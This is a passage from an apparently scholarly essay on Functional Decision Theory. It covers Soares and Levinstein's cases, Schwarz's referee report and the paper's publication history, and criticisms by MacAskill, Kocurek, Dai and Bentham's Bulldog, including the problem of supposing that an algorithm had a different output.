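Climbing is the worst option in every column. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so she never climbs. She goes to one of the cities, meets Death and gets nothing. An FDT agent expects Death wherever she goes, so she compares $0, $0 and $500 and climbs. An EDT agent climbs too. Soares and Levinstein concluded that CDT overlooks a real connection between the agent's choice and Death's. But the case resembles Newcomb's problem in the respect that matters most to a causal decision theorist, because the people who end up better off took an option that was worse in every column. Someone who already accepts this about one-boxers has little reason to judge Olympus differently.

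Soares and Levinstein also defended FDT against Murder Lesion, a case from Joyce. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10 to her country, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Suppose nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who doesn't shoot lacks it. A CDT agent stops deliberating when she thinks she has a 25% chance of having the lesion, because shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as not shooting. If she then shoots a quarter of the time, she averages about −7.5, so she would have done better never to shoot.

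Soares and Levinstein responded to the objection that FDT has the same trouble because nothing the agent's function returns could give her a lesion. They argued that a lesion cannot change what a fixed mathematical function returns either, so it must affect some people's behaviour without going through the function. In one version of the case, some people shoot or hold fire automatically, and the function decides only for the rest. Among the rest, the lesion has its ordinary frequency of 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and an FDT agent shoots. Soares and Levinstein accepted that people who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, and attributed this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists respond similarly when one-boxers point out that two-boxers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

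### The referee's verdict on *Functional Decision Theory*

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal and published much of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already gone through an earlier round and still had serious problems. He thought their decision was understandable. He does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers.

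Schwarz thinks that FDT is wrong and calls some of its recommendations "insane", but he did not count this against publication, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers. He judged the paper on whether it made a significant point, was clearly written, placed itself correctly in the existing literature and supported its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought it met only the first of these standards.

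Schwarz's main complaint about clarity was that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed inconsistent about what the agent is supposed to imagine. In much of the paper, they seemed to ask what would happen if she took one box, but elsewhere they asked what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. If they meant the former, he wrote, FDT would be a special case of CDT as Gibbard, Harper and Joyce conceive it, combined with unusual beliefs about what would happen. He advised them to drop all claims of that kind and talk only about what FDT recommends, and he listed passages to change. He also wanted them to say more about how an agent should revise her probabilities when she supposes something mathematically impossible.

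Schwarz objected to some claims that the paper did not back up. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that a representation theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler requirements on an agent's preferences, could easily be adapted to FDT. Schwarz did not require them to have such a theorem, but he doubted that Joyce's would carry over, because FDT appeared to conflict with its first two conditions. He also objected that they kept writing that FDT "outperforms" its rivals without giving a measure of performance that supporters of those rivals would accept.

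Schwarz called Yudkowsky and Soares's criticisms of CDT and EDT largely "unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". Defenders of EDT such as Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that medical cases like the smoking lesion would have to be highly unusual to cause trouble for the theory. Most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets the coin case wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares discussed almost none of the many detailed formulations of CDT apart from Pearl's. They also didn't mention Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", both of which Schwarz considered very close to FDT. The public version of the paper does name Gauthier as a precursor, so Schwarz may have meant the specific proposal in that book, or read a different draft.

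He denied that the journal had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders or had broken some obscure academic convention. The main reason, he wrote, was that the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thought a few more rounds of major revision would probably have made the paper publishable.

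The other paper's success gives him some support, since it defended the same theory and had an author from MIRI, yet still appeared in a leading journal. But Levinstein had both professional training and standing, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Standing probably mattered less, because the version prepared for the journal did not name the authors. Being an outsider can also hurt a paper before a referee sees it, because someone without training in a field is less likely to know its literature or which claims its members will dispute. Several of Schwarz's complaints were about such gaps in knowledge.

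His verdict was also more favourable than "rejection" suggests. He was a specialist who thought Yudkowsky and Soares's theory was badly wrong, yet he judged their point significant and their paper within reach of publication. A recommendation to revise is well short of an acceptance, but the two had no formal training in philosophy and no academic co-author, and people in that position very rarely get that far at a good philosophy journal.

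### What changed before publication

In November 2019, MIRI added a note to its announcement saying that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version of the workshop paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) now listed Levinstein first. Its abstract described EDT and CDT as facing "counterexamples", where the 2017 version had "fatal counterexamples". It also omitted the original's closing warning that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

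The authors weakened their claim about the rival theories, but they also removed the most important qualification about their own theory from the part of the paper that most people read. They kept it elsewhere in the published version, where Kocurek quotes them as writing that FDT needs "a more worked out theory" of counterpossibles to succeed.

An anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, written for journal review, contains more substantial changes, the most important of which concerns predictors. In 2017, Soares and Levinstein wrote that Death runs a copy or near copy of the agent's decision procedure, and that good predictors in general use the same procedure as the person they predict, or a similar one. In the manuscript, this is only one possibility, and Death might instead look the agent up in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, they argue, its entry still depends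 on her algorithm, because the entry is "Damascus" only if her algorithm returns "stay".

This change lets FDT apply to many more predictors, but it raises the question of which correlations count. The manuscript uses a new example to show that some do not. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her algorithm does not affect her eye colour. In a footnote, the manuscript acknowledges that FDT needs a more general account of when a prediction depends on an algorithm, and suggests that an agent can work out part of the answer from her conditional probabilities. The eye-colour example is an easy case, and does not help much with a predictor who uses a mixture of clues, only some of which reflect how the agent reasons.

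The manuscript is also more careful about CDT. The workshop version assumed that a CDT agent who is torn between Damascus and Aleppo will toss a mental coin weighted to match her beliefs about what she will do. But Joyce permits her to go to either city, and another philosopher, Frank Arntzenius, thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe at that point. In the manuscript, the mental coin is an additional option, and Death can predict how it lands. The manuscript adds that without the coin, CDT would still allow her to pay to go to Aleppo, and that Death on Olympus is a counterexample in either case.

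Another revision concerned whose algorithm the agent is thinking about. The 2017 formulas referred to the output of FDT from the start. The manuscript first defines a general term, "MyAlgorithm", for whatever procedure the agent uses, and then turns to agents whose procedure follows FDT. Schwarz had complained that *Functional Decision Theory* was unclear about what the agent should suppose. The change partly answers that kind of complaint, though nothing indicates that it was a response to him.

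The conclusion also changed. In 2017, Soares and Levinstein wrote that FDT could succeed only if someone developed a theory of logical impossibility. The manuscript adds the alternative of reformulating FDT to avoid the problem, and describes FDT as underspecified until one or the other exists.

### Citations since 2020

Most of the later works that cite FDT treat it as one option among several. Kocurek, the causal decision theorist who tried to repair its account of counterpossibles, gives it the most attention. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) uses it as an example. David Lewis had used Newcomb's problem to argue that EDT recommends "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis's charge is right but his example is wrong, because FDT and Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" give the same answer as EDT there. Their argument depends on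 FDT being a distinct theory that a reader might take seriously, but not on FDT being true.

Researchers who work with causal models have also cited work on FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) cites both FDT papers and Dai's original forum post. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) cites the paper by Levinstein and Soares.

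*On Dicing with Death*, Lu's undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, lists the two papers among the works that propose to fix CDT because of Ahmed's coin case. Lu argues that CDT does not need fixing. In Lu's view, the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee everything the agent does except where a coin will send her, and once that is explained, it is no longer clear that she should buy the coin. If Lu is right, one of the cases that Soares and Levinstein considered uncontroversial is open to dispute.

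None of this has given FDT equal standing with the two older theories. Fusco (2023) defends CDT in the journal *Noûs* and calls EDT its "main rival". One author's description is weak evidence about a whole field, but it is what we would expect if FDT were still a minority interest.

Much of the criticism has also appeared outside journals. The objections to FDT that Kocurek cites come from Schwarz, on his blog, and MacAskill, on Less Wrong. MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested a quick way of trying to understand the disagreement between the two communities. MacAskill apologised that it was sloppier than he would want a philosophy paper to be, and said he meant it as a sign of respect for the theory's developers.

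### Does any academic decision theorist accept FDT?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that "literally zero" academic decision theorists hold FDT. The post originally made an exception for Levinstein, but the blogger corrected it to say that he does not hold FDT.

Levinstein seems to have been tentative about FDT for some time. University of Illinois' *Ben Levinstein*, a staff profile from when he was an assistant professor there, calls him a proponent "(on some days)" of FDT, which is consistent with the correction. A philosopher can think a theory is worth developing and help write the best case for it without being convinced that it is true. But the correction is a critic's report of Levinstein's view, and it does not give his reasons.

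The figure of zero is harder to confirm. The same blogger had earlier written, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, "I do not know of a single academic decision theorist who accepts FDT", and described people in the field reacting to it with derision. This claim is more cautious because it covers only people the blogger knows of, and neither post reports a survey. The PhilPapers surveys don't settle the matter, because most of the decision theorists who chose one box probably favour EDT, but some could hold a view close to FDT. The claim also leaves out philosophers who work at AI companies or independent institutes.

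Still, nothing in the published record suggests that the true number is large. The most prominent academic defence of FDT has one co-author from MIRI and another who apparently does not accept the theory. The record does not support the blogger's further suggestion that academics have mostly responded with papers explaining why FDT is wrong. The post recommends two critiques, Schwarz's and MacAskill's, and neither is a journal article. Many decision theorists may have rejected FDT after careful thought, but others may never have looked at it closely.

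### Dai's criticism of how MIRI presented the theory

Wei Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, wrote that MIRI had perhaps "mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance. Dai thinks MIRI might have interested more philosophers with the smaller claim that this line of thinking made their subject more puzzling than anyone had realised.

In its 2017 announcement, MIRI wrote that FDT outperformed all earlier theories in every case the paper considered and provided "an elegant account of normative action" for all known decision problems. It conceded in a footnote that no model of decision theory was yet entirely satisfactory.

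Dai listed the problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory:

- UDT assumes that an agent's values do not single out the agent itself. Humans do seem to have selfish values of this kind, and an agent who has them may not want to keep them on reflection.
- Agents may race to commit themselves before others do, and it is not clear how an agent could be updateless about logical facts as well as ordinary observations.
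- Philosophers disagree about what you can infer from the fact that you exist. UDT turns this into a disagreement about preferences, and does not explain where the preferences come from.
- A few CDT agents hidden among many TDT or UDT agents can do better than them, the difficulty that a commenter had raised with Yudkowsky in 2009.
- Games between several agents are generally more confusing under UDT than under CDT.
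- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code. Humans cannot, so they need some other way to judge how closely their decisions match other people's.
- Nobody has settled how to define suppositions about logical facts, or whether the resulting theory would make reasonable decisions.

As far as Dai knew, none of these had a definitive solution, and he was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

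MIRI's way of explaining FDT also misled some readers. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a discussion between MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the FDT paper used terms close to those of CDT to make the idea easier to explain. These readers then took "FDT" to mean only the varieties of UDT most like CDT. Soares added that the paper did not call the theory UDT or cite Dai much partly because Dai did not fully endorse FDT.

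Kocurek's paper is some evidence for Dai's view, because Kocurek rejects FDT but still found one of its puzzles worth working on. But presenting FDT as a set of puzzles would have answered only some of Schwarz's complaints. Yudkowsky and Soares would not have needed to show that their theory outperforms the others, but they would still have had to say clearly what the agent is supposed to imagine, and to discuss the earlier work that Schwarz found missing. Claiming progress also did not necessarily keep a paper out of a good journal, since the *Journal of Philosophy* printed an abstract claiming that FDT "simultaneously solves both sets of counterexamples".

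## Supposing that an algorithm had a different output

The most basic objection to FDT is that it does not give definite advice about the standard cases, and so cannot solve them. According to the objection, an agent who follows FDT needs to know how likely various outcomes would be if a mathematical function had an output other than its actual one, and nobody has an adequate account of how to work out those probabilities. If both claims are true, the theory does not determine the verdicts that its supporters attribute to it.

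Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept both premises. They wanted to write FDT's formula with a "true" operator that would revise an agent's probabilities to fit any logical sentence. They did not know how to define it, so they used a graph instead.

The online essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* uses arithmetic to illustrate that supposing an algorithm had a different output can mean several things. If someone asks you to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, you might imagine that addition works normally except for this pair of numbers, that the plus sign stands for some other operation, that "1048" names a different number, or that everything to the right of the equals sign is in base 16. Or you might take the statement literally, subtract the same numbers from both sides and conclude that 0 is not equal to 0. Similarly, in a world where FDT recommends two boxes, FDT might differ on a single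 input, it might be a different procedure throughout, or the name "FDT" might refer to something else. What else would change depends on which of these the agent imagines.

### Contradictions, coherence and other decisions

Schwarz's referee report gives more specific reasons for doubt. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible to refute it. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a larger one. In such proofs they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even when B is a contradiction. But everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work in the same way, then if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square, so the agent could not put a value on taking both boxes.

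In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill writes that when he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 has a different sum, he imagines one with radically different laws of nature, because those laws depend on mathematics. Such a world might not have atoms, so nothing in it would be worth choosing.

Yudkowsky and Soares's observation that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures is only a partial answer. Someone who wonders what to expect if a conjecture turns out to be false treats it as possibly false. An agent who hasn't finished deliberating can treat her own output the same way. But then she is asking what she would expect if she learned that her function returns "two boxes", which is the kind of question EDT uses.

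*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes using the contradictions to find FDT's recommendation. If supposing a certain output leads to a contradiction, FDT does not have that output, so the agent can discard it and keep whichever option remains. The essay presents this as speculation and acknowledges that FDT has no formal system for doing it. The method also seems to work only if FDT already recommends something, and comparing the options was supposed to determine what FDT recommends.

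Schwarz also worries that the agent's revised probabilities may be incoherent. Let A be the statement that her function returns "two boxes", when it actually returns "one box". When she supposes A, P(A) = 1. She presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the function returns "one box" and therefore entail not-A. Whatever follows from something certain must also be certain, so P(not-A) = 1 as well. The two probabilities add up to 2, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. She could avoid this by giving up her certainty about arithmetic, but then it is hard to see how she could calculate anything.

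This threatens the claim that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT. Such a theorem matters because it supports the rule of maximising expected utility without relying on intuitions about cases such as Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Joyce left open what an agent should suppose when she evaluates an act, and that FDT answers this question differently from CDT. Schwarz replies that Joyce left it only partly open, because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities are still coherent after she supposes an act, and that she is then certain of doing it.

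FDT may violate both assumptions. Judging by the argument about arithmetic, the agent's probabilities would be incoherent. And an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. If she supposes that FDT recommends refusing, she should therefore expect that no one will blackmail her and that she will never actually refuse. Without a representation theorem, FDT lacks a kind of support that CDT has, and the case for it depends more on the examples.

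Schwarz also asks what stays fixed when an agent supposes that FDT has a different output. Suppositions about a particular event at a particular time are fairly well understood, but "FDT returns *a* on input *x*" is not about any time or place. If the agent supposes a different recommendation in one problem, does the recommendation in a second problem stay the same? If it doesn't, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. For example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem might reason that if her function returned "two boxes", it would also return "defect" against her twin, and count the lost cooperation against taking both boxes.

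The usual analysis of the transparent Newcomb problem depends on changing the agent's output for a full box while keeping her output for an empty box the same. This is a reasonable way to draw the graph, but the idea of a function having an impossible output does not require it.

### Which systems run the agent's algorithm?

Even with a good account of impossible suppositions, an FDT agent would need to know which parts of the world run her algorithm. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign's meaning is also reversed there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In MacAskill's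 view, only the two physical processes really exist, and which algorithm each one runs is a matter of interpretation. He thinks the same is true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so under FDT she should take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

A natural reply is that the notation makes no difference. A commenter on Less Wrong pointed out that if you know what one calculator displays, you can work out what the other displays, whatever the signs mean. An agent who is about to take one box can likewise infer what a simulation of her will do, even if the simulation reports its answer in French. This handles the calculators but requires FDT to count two processes as the same whenever some translation turns one into the other. MacAskill had already pointed out that, with enough freedom in choosing the translation, a great many physical processes match a great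 many algorithms. If some process in the American economy matched the agent's algorithm, she would have to suppose that the economy changes along with her choice of boxes. FDT therefore needs a rule for which translations count, so that the simulation that answers in French matches the agent's algorithm and the economy does not.

MacAskill also describes a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so the predictor fills the opaque box for Scots. This predictor does not run or represent the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. A predictor could also rely on the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore recommends two-boxing in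 most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Its supporters could say that the predictions still subjunctively depend on the agent's choice, but he writes that without an account of that relation, FDT is more "a promissory note" than a decision theory.

Several commenters on his post accepted two-boxing in the nationality case, with good reason. An Englishwoman who knows that the predictor looks only at nationality already knows that her box is empty. Taking one box wouldn't even be evidence that it is full, so she should take both under EDT too. Levinstein and Soares had given the same verdict about a predictor who looks only at eye colour. The predictor who relies on past behaviour is a harder case for FDT, because the agent's earlier choices were also outputs of her decision function. Whether a different present output would mean a different prediction depends on which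 other outputs stay fixed, which is Schwarz's question.

Demski was more sympathetic to the objection. He agreed that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing more often than one would like, but he thought a future account of logical counterfactuals would have to fix this, and he didn't see it as a reason to give up. He also suggested that some apparently brute correlations might involve a weak dependence. If 10% of Scots make the same choice because they all grew up with the same fairy tale, one of them might suppose that the others would change their choice if she changed hers, though this might not be enough to change the prediction.

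His other reply was that CDT is also a promissory note, since it takes the causal structure of a problem as given. This is partly true, because philosophers still disagree about what causation is. But the established way to investigate causal structure is to change one thing and see what else changes, and no experiment can make a fixed function return a different output on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT also requires impossible suppositions, because it asks an agent to imagine a different act while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. When a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box, he can also imagine that his decision function returned "one box", as long as he holds the contents of the box fixed.

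MacAskill's charge of discontinuity concerns the boundary between a predictor and a mere correlation. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people inclined to take one box and also directly causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT then recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose another agent checks for the condition and puts the money in. MacAskill assumes that FDT's supporters would switch to one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that an agent's involvement should matter so much. But they need not switch, because an agent who checks for a lesion is like one who checks for blue eyes.

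His other version avoids this reply. In it, the physical condition gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a simulation of the person choosing. At some point FDT's advice must change, and it is hard to believe that a tiny physical difference could make one-boxing rational. Commenters answered that every decision theory has thresholds. For example, if the price of one hotel gradually rises, at some point you should book the other one. The comparison works only if the value of one-boxing and two-boxing also changes gradually, as the value of booking each hotel does. Suppose the agent gives probability *d* to the hypothesis that a perfect predictor's forecast depends on her function, and otherwise regards the forecast as fixed. One-boxing is then worth d × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing. The two options are equally good when *d* is 0.1%, so it isn't strange that her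 choice changes there.

If dependence is instead all or nothing, and she knows every physical detail, the value of one-boxing jumps by a million dollars from one case to the next. Uncertainty can smooth out the jump only if there is a fact for her to be uncertain about, and MacAskill's argument about the calculators is meant to show that there is no such fact. The discontinuity objection therefore adds little to the indeterminacy objection. FDT's supporters could answer both objections if they could say when, and to what degree, one system depends on another's algorithm.

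### Kocurek's reply

Kocurek disputes both premises of the original objection. He argues that FDT usually doesn't require counterpossibles, and that it can probably handle them when it does.

The first argument depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's algorithm". "The number of planets" is similarly ambiguous. The number of planets could have been seven, because there might have been fewer planets, but the number eight, which is the actual number of planets, could not have been seven. "The agent's algorithm" can likewise mean whichever algorithm the agent uses (the *de dicto* reading) or the particular function that she actually uses (the *de re* reading). It could have returned something else on the *de dicto* reading, because she might have used a different algorithm, but not on the *de re* reading.

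Kocurek writes δ for the function that the agent actually uses and δ̂ for whichever function she uses in the situation under consideration. Supposing that δ̂ recommends two-boxing is then an ordinary matter of supposing that the agent is different. Schwarz had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use something similar, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to give the verdicts that FDT's supporters want. If the agent had used an algorithm that recommends two-boxing, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty, so she takes one box. If her algorithm had recommended fleeing Damascus, Death's book would have listed Aleppo, so she stays. Her algorithm does not cause or explain the lesion she was born with, so she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant of FDT in which the agent imagines using a different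 function, but rejected it because the predictor modelled the one she actually uses. Kocurek's version avoids this problem if the imagined difference begins early enough, because the predictor would then have studied the different algorithm.

The whichever-algorithm reading also suits people better, since most of us do not know what algorithm we use. Someone who imagines her algorithm recommending two boxes should normally conclude that she would be using some other algorithm, not that mathematics would be different. The fixed-function reading is appropriate only for an agent who meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

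P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends *a*) = 1

The double bar means "on the supposition that", in the sense of what would be so rather than what one would learn. The condition requires the agent to be certain that she would still be using δ both if whatever algorithm she uses recommended *a* and if δ did. Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings are then equivalent. If she would be using δ whatever happened, her algorithm could recommend something else only if δ did, which is again impossible.

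Few people meet this condition. Kocurek imagines that someone might meet it after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans, or that a decision theorist might become so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. A more realistic example is an artificial agent that can read its own source code, which is the kind of agent FDT was first meant for. FDT's developers also often write about what FDT recommends rather than what an agent's algorithm recommends, as though the agent already knew that she followed FDT. Kocurek's first argument is therefore weakest when applied to the agents that FDT was designed for.

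The whichever-algorithm reading also has a problem in cases without a predictor, which Kocurek does not discuss. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two causally unconnected species that arrive at the same decision theory. If a member of one species played a prisoner's dilemma against a member of the other, her counterpart would still have used the old algorithm even if she had used a different one. On the whichever-algorithm reading, her supposition therefore changes only her own choice, so she defects, as a follower of CDT would. On the fixed-function reading, both choices change together because both players compute the same function. If the players had been copied from one template, she could perhaps imagine that the template had been different. But when the players merely happen to reason alike, FDT seems to need the impossible supposition to recommend cooperation.

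### Reinterpreting "not" and "and"

Kocurek's second argument is that impossible suppositions are manageable. Philosophers have already proposed several accounts of them. Some accounts add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank all the worlds by similarity to the actual world. Others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. Kocurek prefers a third, which treats an impossible supposition as a change in how we interpret words.

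Kocurek uses it to answer Schwarz's worry about coherence. Suppose an agent imagines a contradiction, "A and not A". Under this supposition she gives probability 1 to both A and "not A", which appears to break the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek thinks the rule only appears to be broken because "not" is used in two ways. In the laws of probability, "not" has the meaning intended by the theorist who states them, so "not A" is true exactly when A isn't. The agent's "not" is part of her own thinking, and it may work differently under a strange supposition.

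Intuitionists, who reject part of classical logic, are a less exotic example. They do not accept that every statement of the form "A or not A" is true, so an intuitionist may give such a statement a probability below 1. A classical theorist describing her can still say that the probability she gives A and the probability left over add up to 1. Kocurek writes ¬ and ∧ for the agent's "not" and "and", and − and ∩ for the theorist's. After the agent supposes a contradiction, P(A ∧ ¬A) can equal 1 while P(A ∩ −A) equals 0, so her probabilities obey the usual laws as the theorist states them, even though she is imagining something impossible.

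This approach also lets her evaluate impossible suppositions. She pairs different interpretations of her words with different ways the world might be, and picks out the pairs that make the supposition true. Then she checks what else is true in those pairs. Not everything is true in them, so she avoids Schwarz's round square. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that this approach yields the same logic as impossible worlds for a simple language of "if it were so" statements, although the two diverge in richer languages.

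But an agent can reinterpret her words in very many ways, and only some are reasonable for a given purpose. Kocurek says that the reasonable ones depend on the context, and that his proposal is not a complete theory. Most of the listed ways to read "6288 + 1048 is not 7336" were reinterpretations, and they differed on what else would change. FDT needs the interpretations on which the predictor's forecast changes and the lesion doesn't. Kocurek shows that an agent's probabilities under an impossible supposition can be coherent, but he doesn't show which coherent probabilities she should have. His reply also leaves half of the problem with Joyce's theorem unsolved, because an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing blackmail may still expect never to get the chance to refuse.

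Kocurek suggests that perhaps no single method works in every case. Artificial agents might learn through experience which graphs or rankings of worlds lead to the highest utility in typical situations. That could be good enough for an engineer, but not for a philosopher who wants to know which of an agent's correlations should matter to her. The training would need a measure of success, and the decision theories measure success differently.

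### The collapse into updateless EDT

An apparently simpler solution is to treat the agent's output as something she might learn. She doesn't yet know what her algorithm will return, so she can ask how much utility she would expect if she learned that it returns "one box", and how much if she learned that it returns "two boxes". This requires only conditional probabilities, so she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argued that this turns FDT into updateless EDT, a version of EDT that recommends whatever would have led you to expect the most utility at the start of time.

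On the evidential version, however, the agent can no longer ignore mere correlations. Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and that the predictor checks only for the gene. Learning that your algorithm returns "one box" would be evidence that you lack the gene and that the opaque box is full. On this version, you should therefore take one box, although FDT's supporters think you should take both, because your algorithm has no influence over your genes.

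The smoking lesion becomes a problem again for the same reason. An agent who learns that her algorithm returns "smoke" should expect a higher risk of cancer, so she abstains, as a naive follower of EDT would. Yudkowsky and Soares had presented the ability to both take one box and smoke as one of FDT's main advantages.

Bentham's Bulldog considers a repair on which the agent treats her output as evidence only about other algorithms. A lesion is not an algorithm, so she could ignore it. But an algorithm might check for the lesion and, if she has it, damage her health and make her more likely to smoke. Her output would then be evidence about another algorithm's output, so she would again abstain from smoking. The blogger concludes that FDT needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are related that does not rely on how often their outputs match, or on irrelevant similarities such as whether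 two agents make the same kinds of jokes. He doubts that any such measure exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that some supporters of FDT hope to define it evidentially, by conditioning on logical facts, although they had no definition of probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence. Demski thought that "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them, went a long way towards answering the worry about coherence. But he conceded that it had so far produced only an evidential kind of supposition, closer in spirit to EDT.

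The objection does not apply directly to Kocurek, because he does not use conditional probabilities. His agent asks what would happen if her algorithm recommended smoking, not what she would believe if she learned that it did, and he keeps the lesion fixed because the algorithm does not cause or explain it. On the whichever-algorithm reading, this is an ordinary causal judgment, and a causal decision theorist has little reason to object to it. On the fixed-function reading, it is a judgment about what a mathematical fact explains, and an account of that is still missing. Kocurek therefore avoids the collapse, but for an agent who knows her own algorithm, he does so by assuming the distinction that Bentham's Bulldog wants FDT's supporters to explain.

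Accepting updateless EDT would undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to have a third theory with the advantages of both older ones, but they could keep most of their practical advice. Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem. It also recommends refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, their preferred case against EDT, because before the letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites and costs more on average. The two theories disagree mainly in cases about lesions and genes, where an evidentialist can try the tickle defence, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommended dropping the smoking lesion as an example.

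### A version without impossible suppositions

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog by a self-described published decision theorist, concedes that FDT relies on counterpossibles and on an undefined notion of sameness. Its proposed replacement, p-FDT, starts from what CDT recommends. The agent then looks for processes that match her own decision process once she relabels their inputs and outputs. For each one, she works out the best policy assuming the process will follow her choice, weighted by her probability that the match is real. She departs from CDT only if this gives higher expected utility.

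The agent must be able to find and check the match by ordinary means. She might compare two programs' code, feed both of them unusual inputs to see whether they diverge, or run randomised trials to find out whether a predictor is tracking people's decisions or only their genes. The calculators with opposite signs pass such tests, but the gene and the lesion do not, so she takes both boxes when the predictor reads genes, and she smokes in the lesion case. Nobody has found a match between the American economy and a person's decisions that the person could use.

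This gives the agent a way to choose when she meets a predictor, which the original theory did not. But when she works out the best policy, she still assumes that a simulation of her would have followed a policy she may not adopt. That is close to the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected because it led back to the same impossible supposition. Unlike that variant, p-FDT adopts the assumption as a fixed rule of calculation and makes no claim about what an impossible world would be like. The author admits that this rule can fail, for example if a predictor rewards the agent for choosing her second-best option.

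The tests are also most informative for exact copies and faithful simulations, where the answer was already fairly clear. When a perceptive human predicts people by instinct, the author thinks the prediction has a real but limited connection to the agent's decision, and that the agent should usually take both boxes. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is roughly this kind of predictor, though far more accurate. Neither Kocurek's work nor p-FDT yet provides a general standard for how closely such a person's judgment must follow an agent's reasoning before it counts as depending on her algorithm.

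## Cases where the theory takes the option known to be worse

If FDT's supporters could say exactly when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm, the theory would give definite advice, but some critics think that advice would sometimes be terrible. In their cases, an agent knows her situation and knows that one option is much worse for her than another. FDT recommends the worse option because, if her decision function returned the better one, she would probably have been in a worse situation to begin with.

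### Ruin or a dollar

Schwarz describes the simplest of these cases, Blackmail, in the post that contains his referee report. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but occasionally makes mistakes. You are certain you will never face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter anyone else.

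A causal decision theorist pays, because paying costs $1 and refusing brings ruin. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because once the threat has arrived, learning that you paid tells you that you lost only $1.

An FDT agent considers what would happen if her function returned "pay" or "refuse" in response to a threat. Suppose that ruin is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer threatens everyone he expects to pay, and by mistake he also threatens one in ten million of the people who would refuse. Returning "pay" then costs $1, and returning "refuse" costs $1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.10 on average. She therefore refuses, and if she is one of the people threatened by mistake, she is ruined when she could have paid $1.

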